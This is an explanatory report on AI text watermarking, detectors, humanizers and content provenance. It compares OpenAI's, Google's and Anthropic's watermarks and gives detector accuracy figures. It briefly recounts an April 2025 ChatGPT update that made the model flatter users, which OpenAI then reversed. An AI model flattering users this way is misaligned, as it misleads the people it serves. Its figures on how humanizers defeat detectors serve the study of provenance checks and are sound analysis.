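The survey supports only one part of this table. It asked users what they would do if only ChatGPT had a watermark, not what they would do if every chatbot had one. Some might dislike watermarks enough to use all chatbots less. If each provider lost 5 units as a result, both would be better off without watermarks, and they would face no dilemma. Readers and teachers might still want watermarks, but this game includes only the providers.

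Real markets also have more than two providers. Willison argues that watermarking is ineffective and a competitive disadvantage, because anyone determined to cheat can pick a model that doesn't watermark its text. This overstates the problem if most people stay with the popular chatbots. Brookings suggests the more modest aim of making evasion hard enough that most AI content remains identifiable.

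The table also doesn't explain why Google put watermarks in Gemini's text before the EU required them. The Batch's *Watermarking is a No-Go* had argued that market incentives would keep creators from doing this. Google may have been able to do it partly because few users knew, since a provider loses only customers who hear about a watermark and care. Many users were angry when Anthropic announced a watermark for Claude in August 2026, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that Google had drawn no such anger for doing the same thing.

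### Why OpenAI held it back

Aaronson says that OpenAI's leaders decided against the watermark mostly because they feared customers would dislike it and leave for a competitor without one. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, he says they worried about this "among other things". Aaronson knew the project from the inside, but he also designed the watermark and wanted OpenAI to use it. The Journal similarly reported that employees wavered between OpenAI's commitment to transparency and their wish to attract and keep users.

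In its update, published the same day as the Journal's article, OpenAI gave other reasons and did not mention losing users. It wrote that the watermark was highly accurate and survived changes to parts of a text, but that bad actors could easily defeat it by reworking the whole text. It also worried that a watermark could stigmatize people who rely on AI because English is not their first language.

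Easy circumvention is a real weakness, but OpenAI has used other marks that share it. In early 2024 the company began attaching provenance records to images from its DALL·E 3 model, even though it acknowledges in its case study that unsophisticated users can easily remove the records. OpenAI considered images and audio riskier than text, which may have justified using an imperfect mark for them. But the text watermark it finally released in 2026 is also fragile, so fragility alone can't explain why it hadn't released one earlier.

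The concern about non-native speakers is partly about how readers react to AI use. A watermark might correctly show that a Brazilian engineer used ChatGPT to translate a report into English. That hurts the engineer only if colleagues think less of the report or assume AI also supplied the ideas. This explanation therefore overlaps with consumer aversion. If OpenAI was right about the stigma, it withheld the watermark partly to protect users from the disclosure penalty.

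OpenAI's later conduct offers a little evidence about why it held back the watermark. It left ChatGPT's text unmarked for years, then made the watermark a default only where the law required one. Both of its stated objections still applied in the EU, where many people write English as a second language and rewriting defeats a watermark as easily as anywhere else, so the law seems to have been what changed its decision. But a company with any reason to avoid watermarking, commercial or not, would have behaved the same way. The fear of losing users has the best direct evidence, from Aaronson and the Journal, and probably mattered most. Outsiders can't tell how much it mattered compared with the other reasons.

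### Stigma or punishment

Even if OpenAI withheld the watermark to keep its users, consumer dislike of AI may not be the cause. Users could also object to a watermark for reasons unrelated to whether their audience dislikes AI.

| User | Worry about a watermark | Does it come from readers' dislike of AI? |
|---|---|---|
| A student who hands in a ChatGPT essay | Punishment for breaking the rules | No |
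| A consultant who drafts good reports with ChatGPT | The client will value the same report less | Yes |
| A person who wrote every word unaided | A false accusation | Only if the accuser would object to AI use as such |
| A novelist who cares about every word | The watermark will spoil the prose | No |

Soon after the Journal's article appeared, a commenter on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, argued that a watermark would do good by stopping students who cheat. But the commenter thought it would do harm by stopping workers, such as consultants, whose reports are as good as before and would be rejected only because of AI's reputation. Others replied that nobody is entitled to the extra value people place on human work, and that helping sellers mislead their customers is no reason to oppose a watermark. Both sides assumed that some users benefit from hiding their use of AI.

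The survey can't show how many of the reluctant users were like the consultant. The question about accusations referred to "cheating detection technology", which probably made people think of schools. The 69% who expected false accusations and the "nearly 30%" who would use ChatGPT less could also be entirely different people, since the two figures add up to less than 100%.

Stigma may have played a part, since many employees admit to presenting AI work as their own. But the freelancers whom Hwang and colleagues surveyed mostly kept quiet about using AI because it seemed too ordinary to mention, so they might not have minded a watermark much.

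OpenAI could have separated these motives by telling one group of users that only teachers could check for the watermark, another that only clients and readers could, and a third that nobody outside OpenAI could. If the second group were the most likely to say they would leave, the users would mainly fear their audience. If the first group were, the survey would be evidence about homework and would have little bearing on whether consumers' dislike of AI rewards hiding it.

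The 30% is also only the share of people who said they would use ChatGPT less. That could mean asking one fewer question a week, and they might not do even that. Readers in Abel and Johnson's study said they would pay more for human writing but didn't.

### Whether readers notice a watermark

Researchers can directly test whether watermarking makes prose worse, as some users fear. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) argues that it is unacceptable for a writing tool to sacrifice any clarity or quality for hidden clues about a text's origin.

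Google tested this with SynthID-Text, its text watermark, which builds on Aaronson's idea. According to Anthropic's summary of the 2024 *Nature* paper, Google gave some Gemini users watermarked answers and others ordinary ones, then compared how often people clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. The difference was not statistically significant. In a separate controlled study, raters who compared answers side by side also saw no difference in quality. Anthropic now uses a version of the same method, so it has a stake in the result.

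Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, ran an independent test in 2026 and describes it in *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text*. He used an online quiz with ten questions. For each question, readers saw three answers to the same prompt from Qwen3-30B, an open model, and had to pick the one watermarked with SynthID-Text. Guessing would average 3.33 out of 10.

The first 278 people averaged 3.92 out of ten, but that may not mean any of them could identify the watermarked answers. The watermarked answer was option A in six of the ten questions, and an unusual number of people scored exactly six, apparently by clicking A every time. After Goedecke shuffled the answers, 73 new participants averaged 3.4.

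That second group was too small to rule out a slight ability, up to about 37% right instead of 33%. The quiz later reached around 4,700 responses with an average of 3.44, and with that many people, the difference from the 3.33 expected from guessing is too large to be luck. Goedecke attributes it to people who clicked A throughout, which would score a 4 after the shuffle. The first-round scores support this explanation. About 51 people scored six in that round, when pure guessing would have produced about 16, so roughly 13% of that round's participants seem to have clicked A every time. If the same share did so later and everyone else guessed, the average would be 3.42.

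The quiz was informal, and anyone could have faked a score. It also tested one model on short answers, and a novelist might notice something over 300 pages that a quiz-taker would miss. But the participants were looking for the watermark and had two other answers to compare, which is far more help than an ordinary reader gets.

A watermark that readers can't see can cause a disclosure penalty only if someone runs a detector and reports the result. So how much a watermark harms the user depends largely on who has access to the detector.

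### What OpenAI does with text now

OpenAI announced its textGrain watermark on 5 October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. It applies to eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding tool, for EU users on free and paid plans. Outside the EU, ChatGPT's text has no watermark by default. OpenAI says the regional approach gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback" (quoted in Reece, 2026). In OpenAI's tests, the watermark did not meaningfully affect its Astra model's performance.

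Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can turn the watermark on for some of those models anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. This leaves the choice to businesses that may have a reason to hide their use of AI. If shoppers dislike AI, a company that sells AI-written product descriptions to shops gains nothing commercially by turning the watermark on. It would do so mainly if the law required it or a client asked.

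Few people can check for the watermark. OpenAI lets the public test images and audio for its marks, but it gives the text detector only to researchers and expert organisations that it approves case by case. Rijo reports that OpenAI restricts access because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. The detector shows only whether it has found an OpenAI watermark, and doesn't identify the user or reveal the conversation. For now, a client in Paris who receives a report written by ChatGPT is no better able to expose it than a client in New York, even though only the Paris report is likely to carry the watermark.

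OpenAI's competitors have gone further in some respects. Anthropic is introducing its watermark worldwide, though it says this is because it has no durable way yet to limit the mark to one region. It plans to let customers' software check text for the mark. On 2 December 2026 the French company Mistral published its own design in *Keyrings and TextOrca*. The design detects 91 to 95% of watermarked texts when the detector wrongly flags only one ordinary text in a thousand.

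Google and Anthropic both watermark now, so the survey's condition that "a rival didn't" no longer describes two of OpenAI's main competitors. Outside the EU, OpenAI now has the most favorable position in the table, that of a provider without a watermark whose rivals have one. It is not known whether OpenAI has gained any users as a result. Goedecke predicted in *AI text watermarking is not a big deal* that Anthropic's users would not leave in large numbers and that every provider would be watermarking by 2027. Figures on how many users did leave Claude would be a much better guide to how many users a watermark drives away than what ChatGPT's users said in April 2023.

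## Chatbot style, humanizers and detectors

Scribbr, a website that sells proofreading and citation help to students, offers an AI detector and a humanizer in the same menu. The detector estimates how much of a text AI wrote or refined. The humanizer rewrites AI text to read like human writing, and Scribbr promises on its *AI Humanizer* page that the tool "removes the telltale signs of AI-generated text". Unlike a watermark, both tools work without help from the company whose chatbot wrote the text.

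### How detectors and humanizers sell each other

Scribbr markets its detector to teachers who want to check their students' work, to students who want to "confidently submit" their papers, and to bloggers who fear that search engines will penalise AI text. Selling to both teachers and students can create a cycle:

1. A university starts running essays through a detector.
2. A student who used ChatGPT, or who fears a false alarm, runs the essay through a detector before submitting it.
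3. The score is high. Scribbr's detector doesn't suggest improvements, but the humanizer is two items below it in the menu.
4. The student humanizes the essay.
5. As more humanized essays get through, the university wants a better detector.

Scribbr acknowledges the last step, saying that detectors "will always have to race to keep up" with new models and humanizers. It doesn't say how many of its customers use both tools, so the size of this effect is unknown. Scribbr doesn't promise on its humanizer page that the tool will beat a detector, and it says it tries to prevent fraudulent use of its software. But a company that sells both products has less to gain from a perfect detector than one that sells only detectors, because a perfect detector would make the humanizer useless for hiding AI text.

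Other sellers are more open about the purpose. Boing Boing's paid promotion *ChatGPT writes it, this $40 tool makes it sound like you did* (2026) offers lifetime access to a humanizer for $39.99. If a label on AI-written product descriptions cost the lamp seller about $200 a year, the humanizer would pay for itself within months.

Humanizing has other drawbacks, though. In Tom's Guide's *I tested popular AI humanizers*, the tester found that they made the writing much worse. They can also introduce errors. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) warns that changing a number or rewording a quotation can make a text wrong while barely altering its overall meaning. In one example of humanized text from Jabarian and Imas's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a general remark about respectful language became a 2017 recommendation by the "Council of Mayo Clinic", which the original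 never mentioned. A humanized description of a lamp could likewise give the wrong height, and the buyer would then have good reason to complain, regardless of who wrote it.

### ChatGPT's em dashes

Chatbot companies can themselves remove the telltale signs of AI writing. The best-known sign is the em dash, the long dash that ChatGPT used so often that many readers took it as proof of AI writing. For a long time, ChatGPT kept using it even when users asked it not to. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would now obey if users put the request in their custom instructions, which apply to all their chats. heise online's *Sam Altman* also quotes OpenAI confirming that the change works only for users who ask for it.

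OpenAI therefore did not change ChatGPT's default style. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT achieves a new level of intelligence* notes that some users still got em dashes after asking for none, and suggests that OpenAI had given custom instructions more weight without solving the underlying problem.

Leaving the choice to users affects what readers can infer from an em dash. The people most likely to change the setting are those who want to hide that they use ChatGPT. The remaining em dashes come from users who don't mind others knowing or haven't thought about it, and from people who have always liked em dashes. Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* tells readers they may have to look more closely to spot AI text.

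OpenAI presented the change as a way to make ChatGPT follow instructions better. heise online suggests users also wanted it because the dashes could embarrass people who present ChatGPT's text as their own. Both can be true, because giving users more control over style also gives them more control over what it reveals.

Some AI developers supply humanizers for their own products. Nous Research's *Humanizer* is a set of instructions for the company's agent, Hermes, to use whenever someone asks it to "de-AI" or "un-ChatGPT" a text, such as an essay, a blog post or a line in a résumé.

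### How dislike of AI style can reach a model

Readers' dislike can also change a chatbot's style without anyone at the company choosing to remove a particular habit. Developers commonly use preference training, which in its basic form works like this:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. After many such choices, the company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer.
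4. The company adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

A standard formula links the scores to people's choices. If *a* and *b* are the scores of answers A and B, then:

chance that people prefer A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

Suppose two descriptions of the lamp are equally good, except that A calls it "a testament to timeless craftsmanship". If raters pick A only 45% of the time, the formula gives a score difference of ln(0.45 ÷ 0.55), or about −0.20. The reward model learns to score a description about 0.20 lower for using the phrase, and training makes such phrases rarer. This can happen without the raters mentioning AI or knowing why they preferred B.

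Raters who know that a machine wrote both answers can't be marking one down for its origin. But they may have seen a phrase in so many AI-written posts that it now irritates them. Training on their choices would then make the chatbot sound less like AI, even if the company didn't want to hide anything. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately selected AI-written profiles that people would take for human, and preference training could have a similar effect by accident.

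Preference training could also have the opposite effect. A rater may see "a testament to timeless craftsmanship" once and like it, while a shopper comparing 30 lamps may see it 30 times. So the training can reward a phrase that becomes a sign of AI writing only because the chatbot uses it for everyone. Outsiders can't easily check which effect is stronger, because companies rarely publish their raters' choices.

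OpenAI can respond quickly when users dislike how ChatGPT writes. In April 2025, users complained that an update had made ChatGPT flatter them (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*). Altman agreed that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying", and OpenAI reversed the update (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*). But these users wanted more honest answers, so the episode is not evidence that OpenAI changes its models to hide their origin.

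### Wikipedia's list of AI tells

Volunteer editors at Wikipedia have compiled a public guide to signs of AI writing, to help find undisclosed AI text on the site. The guide is advice rather than official policy, and it warns that people also write in many of these ways, since the models were trained on human writing.

Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder* (2026) lists some of the main signs in Wikipedia's guide to AI writing, including generic phrases, exaggerated claims of importance, a promotional tone and words such as "delve" and "pivotal". Chatbots also use em dashes more often than amateur writers do, and in places where people would more likely use commas or brackets, according to the passage of the guide in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025). This sign is most useful in combination with others, according to the guide.

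The editors care about these signs mainly because they may indicate deeper problems. Literary Hub's *Here's a handy guide to help you spot AI writing* quotes the guide's explanation that chatbots replace specific, unusual facts with generic praise. The list is therefore "not a ban on certain words", and its entries are "potential signs of a problem, not the problem itself". Deleting "pivotal" from an article about a minor painter makes the article harder for editors to find without restoring the missing facts about the painter.

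Others soon used the list to remove the signs from AI writing. In August 2025, Smith (2025) recommended in *How to disguise your AI writing* that people give the list to a chatbot and tell it to avoid everything on it. In January 2026, the entrepreneur Siqi Chen released a free plug-in that gives Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, instructions to avoid 24 of the patterns. beSpacific's *Wikipedia volunteers spent years cataloging AI tells* quotes an Ars Technica report that more than 1,600 people starred the plug-in on the software site GitHub within two days. Chen called it "really handy" that Wikipedia had made the list.

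Writing teachers complained about some of the patterns long before ChatGPT. *Humanizer*, the plug-in's own description, lists filler phrases, vague attributions and the passive voice, for example. A writer with no AI use to hide could follow much of its advice.

Wikipedia's rules now give some editors a reason to hide AI use. In March 2026, English Wikipedia banned editors from using AI to generate or rewrite articles, with exceptions such as copyediting their own text. An editor who breaks that rule needs to avoid the listed signs even if readers would enjoy the article.

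### Better writing or hidden origin

One way to separate the two motives is to ask whether a change would still be worth making if everyone knew that AI had written the text. Cutting a cliché would still improve the sentence, but the only reason to add a spelling mistake is to make readers think a person typed it.

| Change | Would it help if readers knew about the AI? | Motive the source supports |
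|---|---|---|
| Reversing the flattering update (Goldman) | Yes | Better answers |
| Letting users turn off em dashes (heise online) | Only if they dislike the dashes themselves | User control, according to OpenAI; avoiding embarrassment, according to heise online |
| Giving a chatbot Wikipedia's list (Smith) | Partly | Both: the title offers disguise, the text less generic writing |
| Chen's plug-in (*Humanizer*) | Partly | Both: text that sounds "natural and human-written" |
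| Scribbr's humanizer (Scribbr) | Partly | Both |
| The $40 humanizer (Boing Boing) | Little | Hiding |

Improving AI writing can hide its origin even if nobody intends it to. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), researchers trained models further on high-quality books. Writers then compared the results with human work without knowing which was which, and sometimes preferred the AI's. After learning this, many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. Some questioned their own standards, while others decided that the value of writing lies more in its process and intention than in its quality.

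For those writers, the AI text no longer had the faults that made it recognisable, so their only remaining objection was that AI had written it. Readers with the same objection would need a label, watermark or detector to act on it.

### How accurate detectors are

Detectors can flag human text as AI (a false positive) or fail to flag AI text (a miss). The leading detectors now rarely make either mistake on ordinary text of a few hundred words.

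Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors. GPTZero measures how predictable the words are and how much that predictability varies. Pangram and Originality.ai are text classifiers trained on many examples. Epoch AI gave the detectors 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known writers, all from before ChatGPT. It also had three AI models imitate each writer on a subject of the model's choosing, then write an ordinary passage on the same topic from a short prompt.

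| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Ordinary AI passages missed | AI imitations of an author missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 |

A detector with no false positives in 495 passages may still wrongly flag some human writing. If its true false positive rate were about 0.6%, it would have a one-in-twenty chance of producing none in a test this size. Results also depend on the kind of writing. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction, while all three detectors did worst on AI imitations of scientific writing, missing about a quarter or slightly more.

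Jabarian and Imas, two economists at the University of Chicago, tested how text length and humanizing affect detection. They took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, had four AI models write matching ones, and ran the AI versions through a humanizer called StealthGPT. Ranges in the table cover the four models.

| Text | Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed | Humanized AI texts missed |
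|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts, about 970 words | Pangram | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | GPTZero | 0.5% | 0–3% | 44–77% |
| News articles, about 460 words | Pangram | 0.1% | 0–0.3% | 1–4% |
| | GPTZero | 1.0% | 0–2% | 35–57% |
| Amazon reviews, about 80 words | Pangram | 0.5% | 0–0.5% | 3–5% |
| | GPTZero | 2.4% | 0.5–5% | 64–68% |

For Amazon reviews of fewer than 50 words, false positive rates rose to 1.9% for Pangram and 3.0% for GPTZero, and GPTZero missed up to 13% of AI reviews even before a humanizer altered them. This matters to shoppers because much of what they read, such as product descriptions and customer reviews, is short.

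The test probably overstates the detectors' accuracy a little. Jabarian and Imas chose the best cut-off score for each detector and type of text using the same passages on which they then measured its errors. Also, one of the short "AI texts" they print is a chatbot's refusal to write the passage, which is easier to recognise than anything a seller would post.

Pangram's resistance to StealthGPT did not extend to every humanizer. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite the abstracts of 642 academic papers or write new ones. Pangram missed fewer than 3% of the abstracts Gemini wrote from scratch. After the humanizer Undetectable AI processed all the AI versions, Pangram and GPTZero each missed at least 96% of them. The two studies used different humanizers, kinds of text and versions of Pangram, so they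 don't show which difference mattered most. Schools and publishers can't assume that a detector that works against one humanizer will work against another.

Smaller and older tests also found that humanizing makes detectors less accurate. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors* (2025) found that it cut the accuracy of QuillBot's detector from 84% to 58% and GPTZero's from 82% to 52%. Those falls are too large to be chance, even though the test used only 49 texts, but Copyleaks's smaller fall, from 81% to 71%, could be. Scribbr sends people who want more advanced humanizing to QuillBot, which also makes one of these detectors.

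Free research tools seem to lag behind the best commercial ones. *Humanized but Still True?* tested five detectors, not including Pangram or GPTZero, and only one, a general-purpose AI model, separated human text from current AI rewrites reasonably well. Scribbr's *How accurate is the AI detection software?* found a top accuracy of 84% for a paid detector and 68% for a free one. Someone who tries a single free detector may learn little about what the best detectors can do.

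### Light editing and recent human writing

Karr and colleagues also tested the original abstracts. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Pangram flagged 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of recent theology ones. Theologians may now use AI more, or their own style may have moved towards AI's. A long-standing theological style is a less likely explanation, because Pangram flagged none of the older abstracts.

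Pangram flagged 64 to 80% of the abstracts that Gemini had only polished, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49%. Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing carries a higher risk of punishment than using a humanizer to evade detection. The comparison overstates the risk for someone who only wants grammar corrected, because the prompt asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human. Still, a detector's score can't show whose ideas a text contains, so a researcher who polishes an original argument with AI can get the same flag as one who had AI write the whole text.

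### What a flag means among 10,000 texts

As with watermark checks, how far anyone can trust a detector's flags depends on the base rate, which is the share of the checked texts that AI really wrote. It also depends on how many people humanize their AI texts first. Suppose a shop checks 10,000 product reviews, 20% of them AI-written, using GPTZero with the error rates that Jabarian and Imas found for Amazon reviews and text by Gemini 2.0 Flash:

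1. AI wrote 2,000 of the reviews and people wrote 8,000.
2. GPTZero wrongly flags 2.38% of the human reviews, or about 190.
3. It misses 5% of the AI reviews, or 100, and catches the other 1,900.
4. It therefore flags 2,090 reviews, of which 190, or about 9%, are human.

Now suppose that everyone who posted an AI review humanized it with StealthGPT first. GPTZero misses 64% of such reviews, so it catches only 720. The next table compares this with Pangram. Its last row uses the 96.6% miss rate from Karr and colleagues' recent abstracts to illustrate a humanizer whose output Pangram usually misses.

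| Detector and AI text | Human reviews wrongly flagged | AI reviews caught | AI reviews missed | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, ordinary | 190 | 1,900 | 100 | 9% |
| GPTZero, StealthGPT | 190 | 720 | 1,280 | 21% |
| Pangram, ordinary | 40 | 1,990 | 10 | 2% |
| Pangram, StealthGPT | 40 | 1,900 | 100 | 2% |
| Pangram, stronger humanizer | 40 | 68 | 1,932 | 37% |

Humanizing AI-written reviews doesn't increase false accusations, since GPTZero still flags the same 190 human reviews. But a flag becomes weaker evidence that a review is AI-written, because GPTZero catches fewer of the AI-written reviews. A pass also becomes less reliable, since the AI-written share of the reviews that GPTZero passes rises from about 1% to 14%.

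A shop could act only on higher detector scores, but this works better with some detectors than with others. When Jabarian and Imas allowed at most one false positive in 200 human texts, Pangram still caught more than 99% of ordinary AI texts. GPTZero caught none, because its scores were nearly all very high or very low, and no cut-off removed the false positives without also removing correct detections.

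The cost of detection is a smaller obstacle. At the study's 2025 prices, checking all 10,000 reviews would cost about $38 with Pangram and $96 with GPTZero. Investigating every flagged review would be harder to afford, but without an investigation the platform would punish some honest customers.

### Human writers who fear sounding like AI

People who write without AI now also have to worry that their writing will look AI-generated. Newser's *AI Is Stealing Our Em Dashes* reports that an editor told the journalist James Shackell to remove the dashes from an article because "people assume that means it's written by AI". In WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot*, a woman with some background in mental health wrote a careful reply to a stranger's question on Reddit and was accused of posting something a chatbot had written.

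Detectors can also mistake human writing for AI. Betts (2026), in *The AI Detection False Economy*, reports that an article written entirely without AI scored 100%, 78% and 42% AI on different detectors, and that some required payment before giving a result. One article can't establish an error rate, and the results of Epoch AI and of Karr and colleagues suggest that such errors are rare with the best detectors. But a writer can't choose which detector an editor or client uses, and may be judged by a reader who relies on instinct. In Russell and colleagues' study, people unused to AI writing wrongly flagged about half of the human articles as AI.

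Some people respond by changing how they write. Pal (2026) reports in *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes* that detectors are making writers reconsider their vocabulary, sentence structure and punctuation. Hale (2026) reports in *Study finds people are starting to fear sounding like AI* that professional content creators also worry about sounding like AI. Writers who avoid careful structure or the exact technical term may make their text worse for readers, though avoiding "delve" does little harm.

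Nicole Ellison, who studies online communication at the University of Michigan, says "a typo maybe signals that you actually do care" because it suggests that the writer took the time to type the message (Hindi, 2026, *In an age of AI, do typos signal authenticity?*). That fits the evidence that people rate AI work lower partly for a lack of effort. But typos are easy to fake. Garrett Marcy, an office worker quoted by To Vima, uses AI to help with writing, then removes the em dashes and will leave in an accidental typo. As more AI users do this, typos will become weaker evidence of who wrote a text, and honest writers who leave them in will make their work worse without any benefit.

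It is unclear how common such changes are. *Can Humans Detect AI?* compared writers who had seen a warning about AI detection with others who hadn't, and found no difference in any measured feature of their style or in how they used the chatbot. Judges were slightly more likely to pick the warned writers' texts as human, so the texts may have differed in some way the researchers didn't measure. A single warning in an experiment is also a much weaker incentive to hide AI use than the fear of losing a client.

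There is evidence of a change in the other direction. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) describes a University of Southern California study of scientific journals, local news and social media, in which the diversity of writing styles fell sharply after ChatGPT's release. Some of that fall must come from AI-written text, so it doesn't prove that people have changed their own writing. But Axios also reports that words ChatGPT uses often, such as "meticulous", have become more common in everyday conversation, where people aren't pasting in AI text.

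Some writers can move away from AI style while others move towards it. *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026) calls the deliberate avoidance of AI-sounding words an "oppositional pathway" of language change. People who write for a living have the most reason to avoid such words, while everyone else may pick up chatbot habits without noticing. Readers who rely on style to spot AI would then increasingly suspect amateurs who never used it.

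### Who the humanizers' customers are

There seem to be no public figures on how much of the demand for humanizers comes from consumers' dislike of AI and how much from schools, employers or fear of search engines. The products' marketing gives some clues. Universities often run detectors, but shoppers and novel readers rarely do, so a promise to get text past a detector appeals mainly to people who face an official check. A promise to make text sound natural can also appeal to people who face only readers.

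By that measure, schools probably account for the largest share. Scribbr also edits dissertations and college admission essays, and one of the settings Karr and colleagues chose in Undetectable AI was "Doctorate". Students also have more to lose than most sellers. Being caught can mean failing a course, while an AI label lowered the ratings of short stories by only about 6%. The risk of failing would give students a reason to pay for a humanizer even if nobody disliked reading AI text.

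There is less evidence for the other groups. Nous Research lists résumés among the texts its humanizer can rewrite, which suggests some demand from job applicants. Scribbr's pitch to bloggers is about search rankings. But a search engine that demotes AI text may do so because its users dislike it, so bloggers' fear of being demoted could partly reflect consumer dislike. The same is true when a publisher bans AI to protect its reputation with readers.

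Consumer dislike probably affects everyday style changes more than humanizer sales. Shackell's editor worried about what readers would assume, and ChatGPT users who turn off em dashes often want their emails and posts to sound like their own work. If readers stopped caring who wrote a text, these people would have much less reason to hide AI's part, but most students would still have to get past their university's detector.

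Humanizer companies could partly answer the question from their own sales records. If sales fall sharply during the summer holidays and rise again before exams, most customers are students. Steadier sales through the year would suggest marketers, authors and job applicants. A short survey of new customers could show which of them are worried about an official check and which are worried about how their readers will react.

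## Content Credentials and human-made labels

Content Credentials is the main format for provenance records, which give a work's origin directly, whereas a detector has to infer it from the work alone. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains the underlying standard. OpenAI notes that camera makers, news organisations and AI companies all use the format. The same technology can therefore be used to show that the lamp seller's picture is AI-made or to support a rival's claim to have photographed a real lamp.

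### The signed record of one photograph

Suppose the rival makes lamps by hand and photographs one with a camera that supports the standard. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, names the parts of the record, and C2PA also gives a photograph like this one as an example:

1. The camera writes a set of statements, known as assertions. They describe the camera and include a thumbnail of the photograph.
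2. The camera computes a hash of the photograph, a short code that depends on every part of the image data, and adds it to the assertions.
3. It lists the assertions in a document, the claim, and signs the claim with a secret key.
4. It packs the assertions, the claim and the signature into one unit, the manifest, and stores this inside the JPEG file.

The hash ties the record to this one photograph. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a code of 64 letters and digits. If the lamp maker brightened a single pixel, the code would be completely different, and an ordinary forger has no practical way to make another picture with the same code. If someone moved the record to another picture, the hash would not match.

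The signature protects the record itself. Only the holder of the secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. If someone deleted an edit from the record, the check would fail.

When the lamp maker crops the photograph in software that supports the standard, the software logs the crop, computes a hash of the new file, signs a new record and keeps the camera's record with it. A buyer's software can later check the signature and the signer's credentials, recompute the hash and compare it with the one in the record. If these checks pass, the buyer can see which devices and programs handled the picture, and when.

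According to Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024), the signature on a Content Credential normally belongs to the maker of the camera or software, not to the photographer. The draft standard adds an optional statement that lets a named person prove control of a digital identity and record their role in the work. Without that statement, the buyer learns that a certain camera took the picture, but not who was using it.

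Even a perfect record covers only the file's history, so the lamp seller could display an AI-made image of a lamp on a good monitor, photograph the screen and get a genuine camera record.

### What a missing record means

| What happens to the photograph | What checking software finds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A valid record |
| Someone edits it in a program that leaves the old record in place | A hash that doesn't match the picture |
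| Someone changes the record | A signature that doesn't match the record |
| Someone takes a screenshot, or a website drops the record during an upload | No record |

If a file doesn't match its Content Credentials, the buyer can tell that something has changed. But a screenshot is a new file that never had credentials, so there is no mismatch to detect. Many real photographs never had them either, so a buyer can conclude very little from their absence.

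In an example with invented figures, a shop has 1,000 pictures, of which 300 are AI-made and 700 are photographs. The generators attached records to 240 of the AI-made pictures, but only 60 still have one after screenshots and uploads. None of the photographs has a record. That leaves 940 pictures without a record, of which 240, or about 26%, are AI-made. Before checking for a record, a buyer would put the chance that a picture is AI-made at 30%, so finding no record lowers that chance only slightly.

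A watermark in the pixels can fill part of this gap. If software that looked for both signals caught 216 of the 240 marked pictures, only 84 of the remaining 784 (about 11%) would be AI-made. The C2PA standard also lets software use a watermark to find a stored copy of a lost record.

The simplest kind of pixel watermark works a little like the green list for text:

1. A secret key generates a random-looking pattern with a value of +1 or −1 for every pixel.
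2. Software adds the pattern to the pixels' brightness, which usually runs from 0 to 255. Nobody can see a change of 1.
3. To check a picture, a detector with the key takes each pixel's difference from the average brightness, multiplies it by the pattern's value at that point and adds up the results.

The positive and negative results roughly cancel out in an ordinary picture, but a watermark adds 1 to the total for every pixel. If brightness typically varies by about 50, a watermarked picture with *N* pixels has a total about √*N* ÷ 50 standard deviations above zero. For a million pixels that is 20, which would almost never happen by chance. Heavy cropping can defeat a watermark because cutting the picture to 10,000 pixels lowers the figure to 2, which about one in 44 unmarked pictures would reach.

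A fixed pattern would also fail if the image were resized, because the pixels would no longer line up with it. SynthID instead uses neural networks trained to handle such changes.

OpenAI warns that a signal found by its checker shows only that one of its tools processed the picture, not how much of it came from AI. A photographer who used ChatGPT to remove a cable from a real photograph could get the same result as a seller who used it to generate a picture of a lamp that doesn't exist.

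### Meta's "Made with AI" label

Few shoppers will inspect a file's record, so somebody has to turn it into a notice they can see. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began doing this in May 2024. Its software checked uploaded files for standard AI signals and labeled the posts that contained them "Made with AI".

The label soon appeared on real photographs. In tests, the photography site PetaPixel triggered it by editing a "tiny speck" with Photoshop's generative fill tool (Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*). Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found the label on a picture taken on film at a basketball game 40 years earlier (APH Networks' *Instagram’s ‘Made with AI’ label swapped out for ‘AI info’*, reposted from The Verge). Souza suspected that cropping the picture with an Adobe tool and flattening it had triggered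 the label.

In PetaPixel's tests, the signal was accurate because Photoshop had used AI on the speck. Meta's wording was misleading because it made a retouched photograph sound like a generated one. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a case study that Meta wrote, acknowledges that the label surprised many creators.

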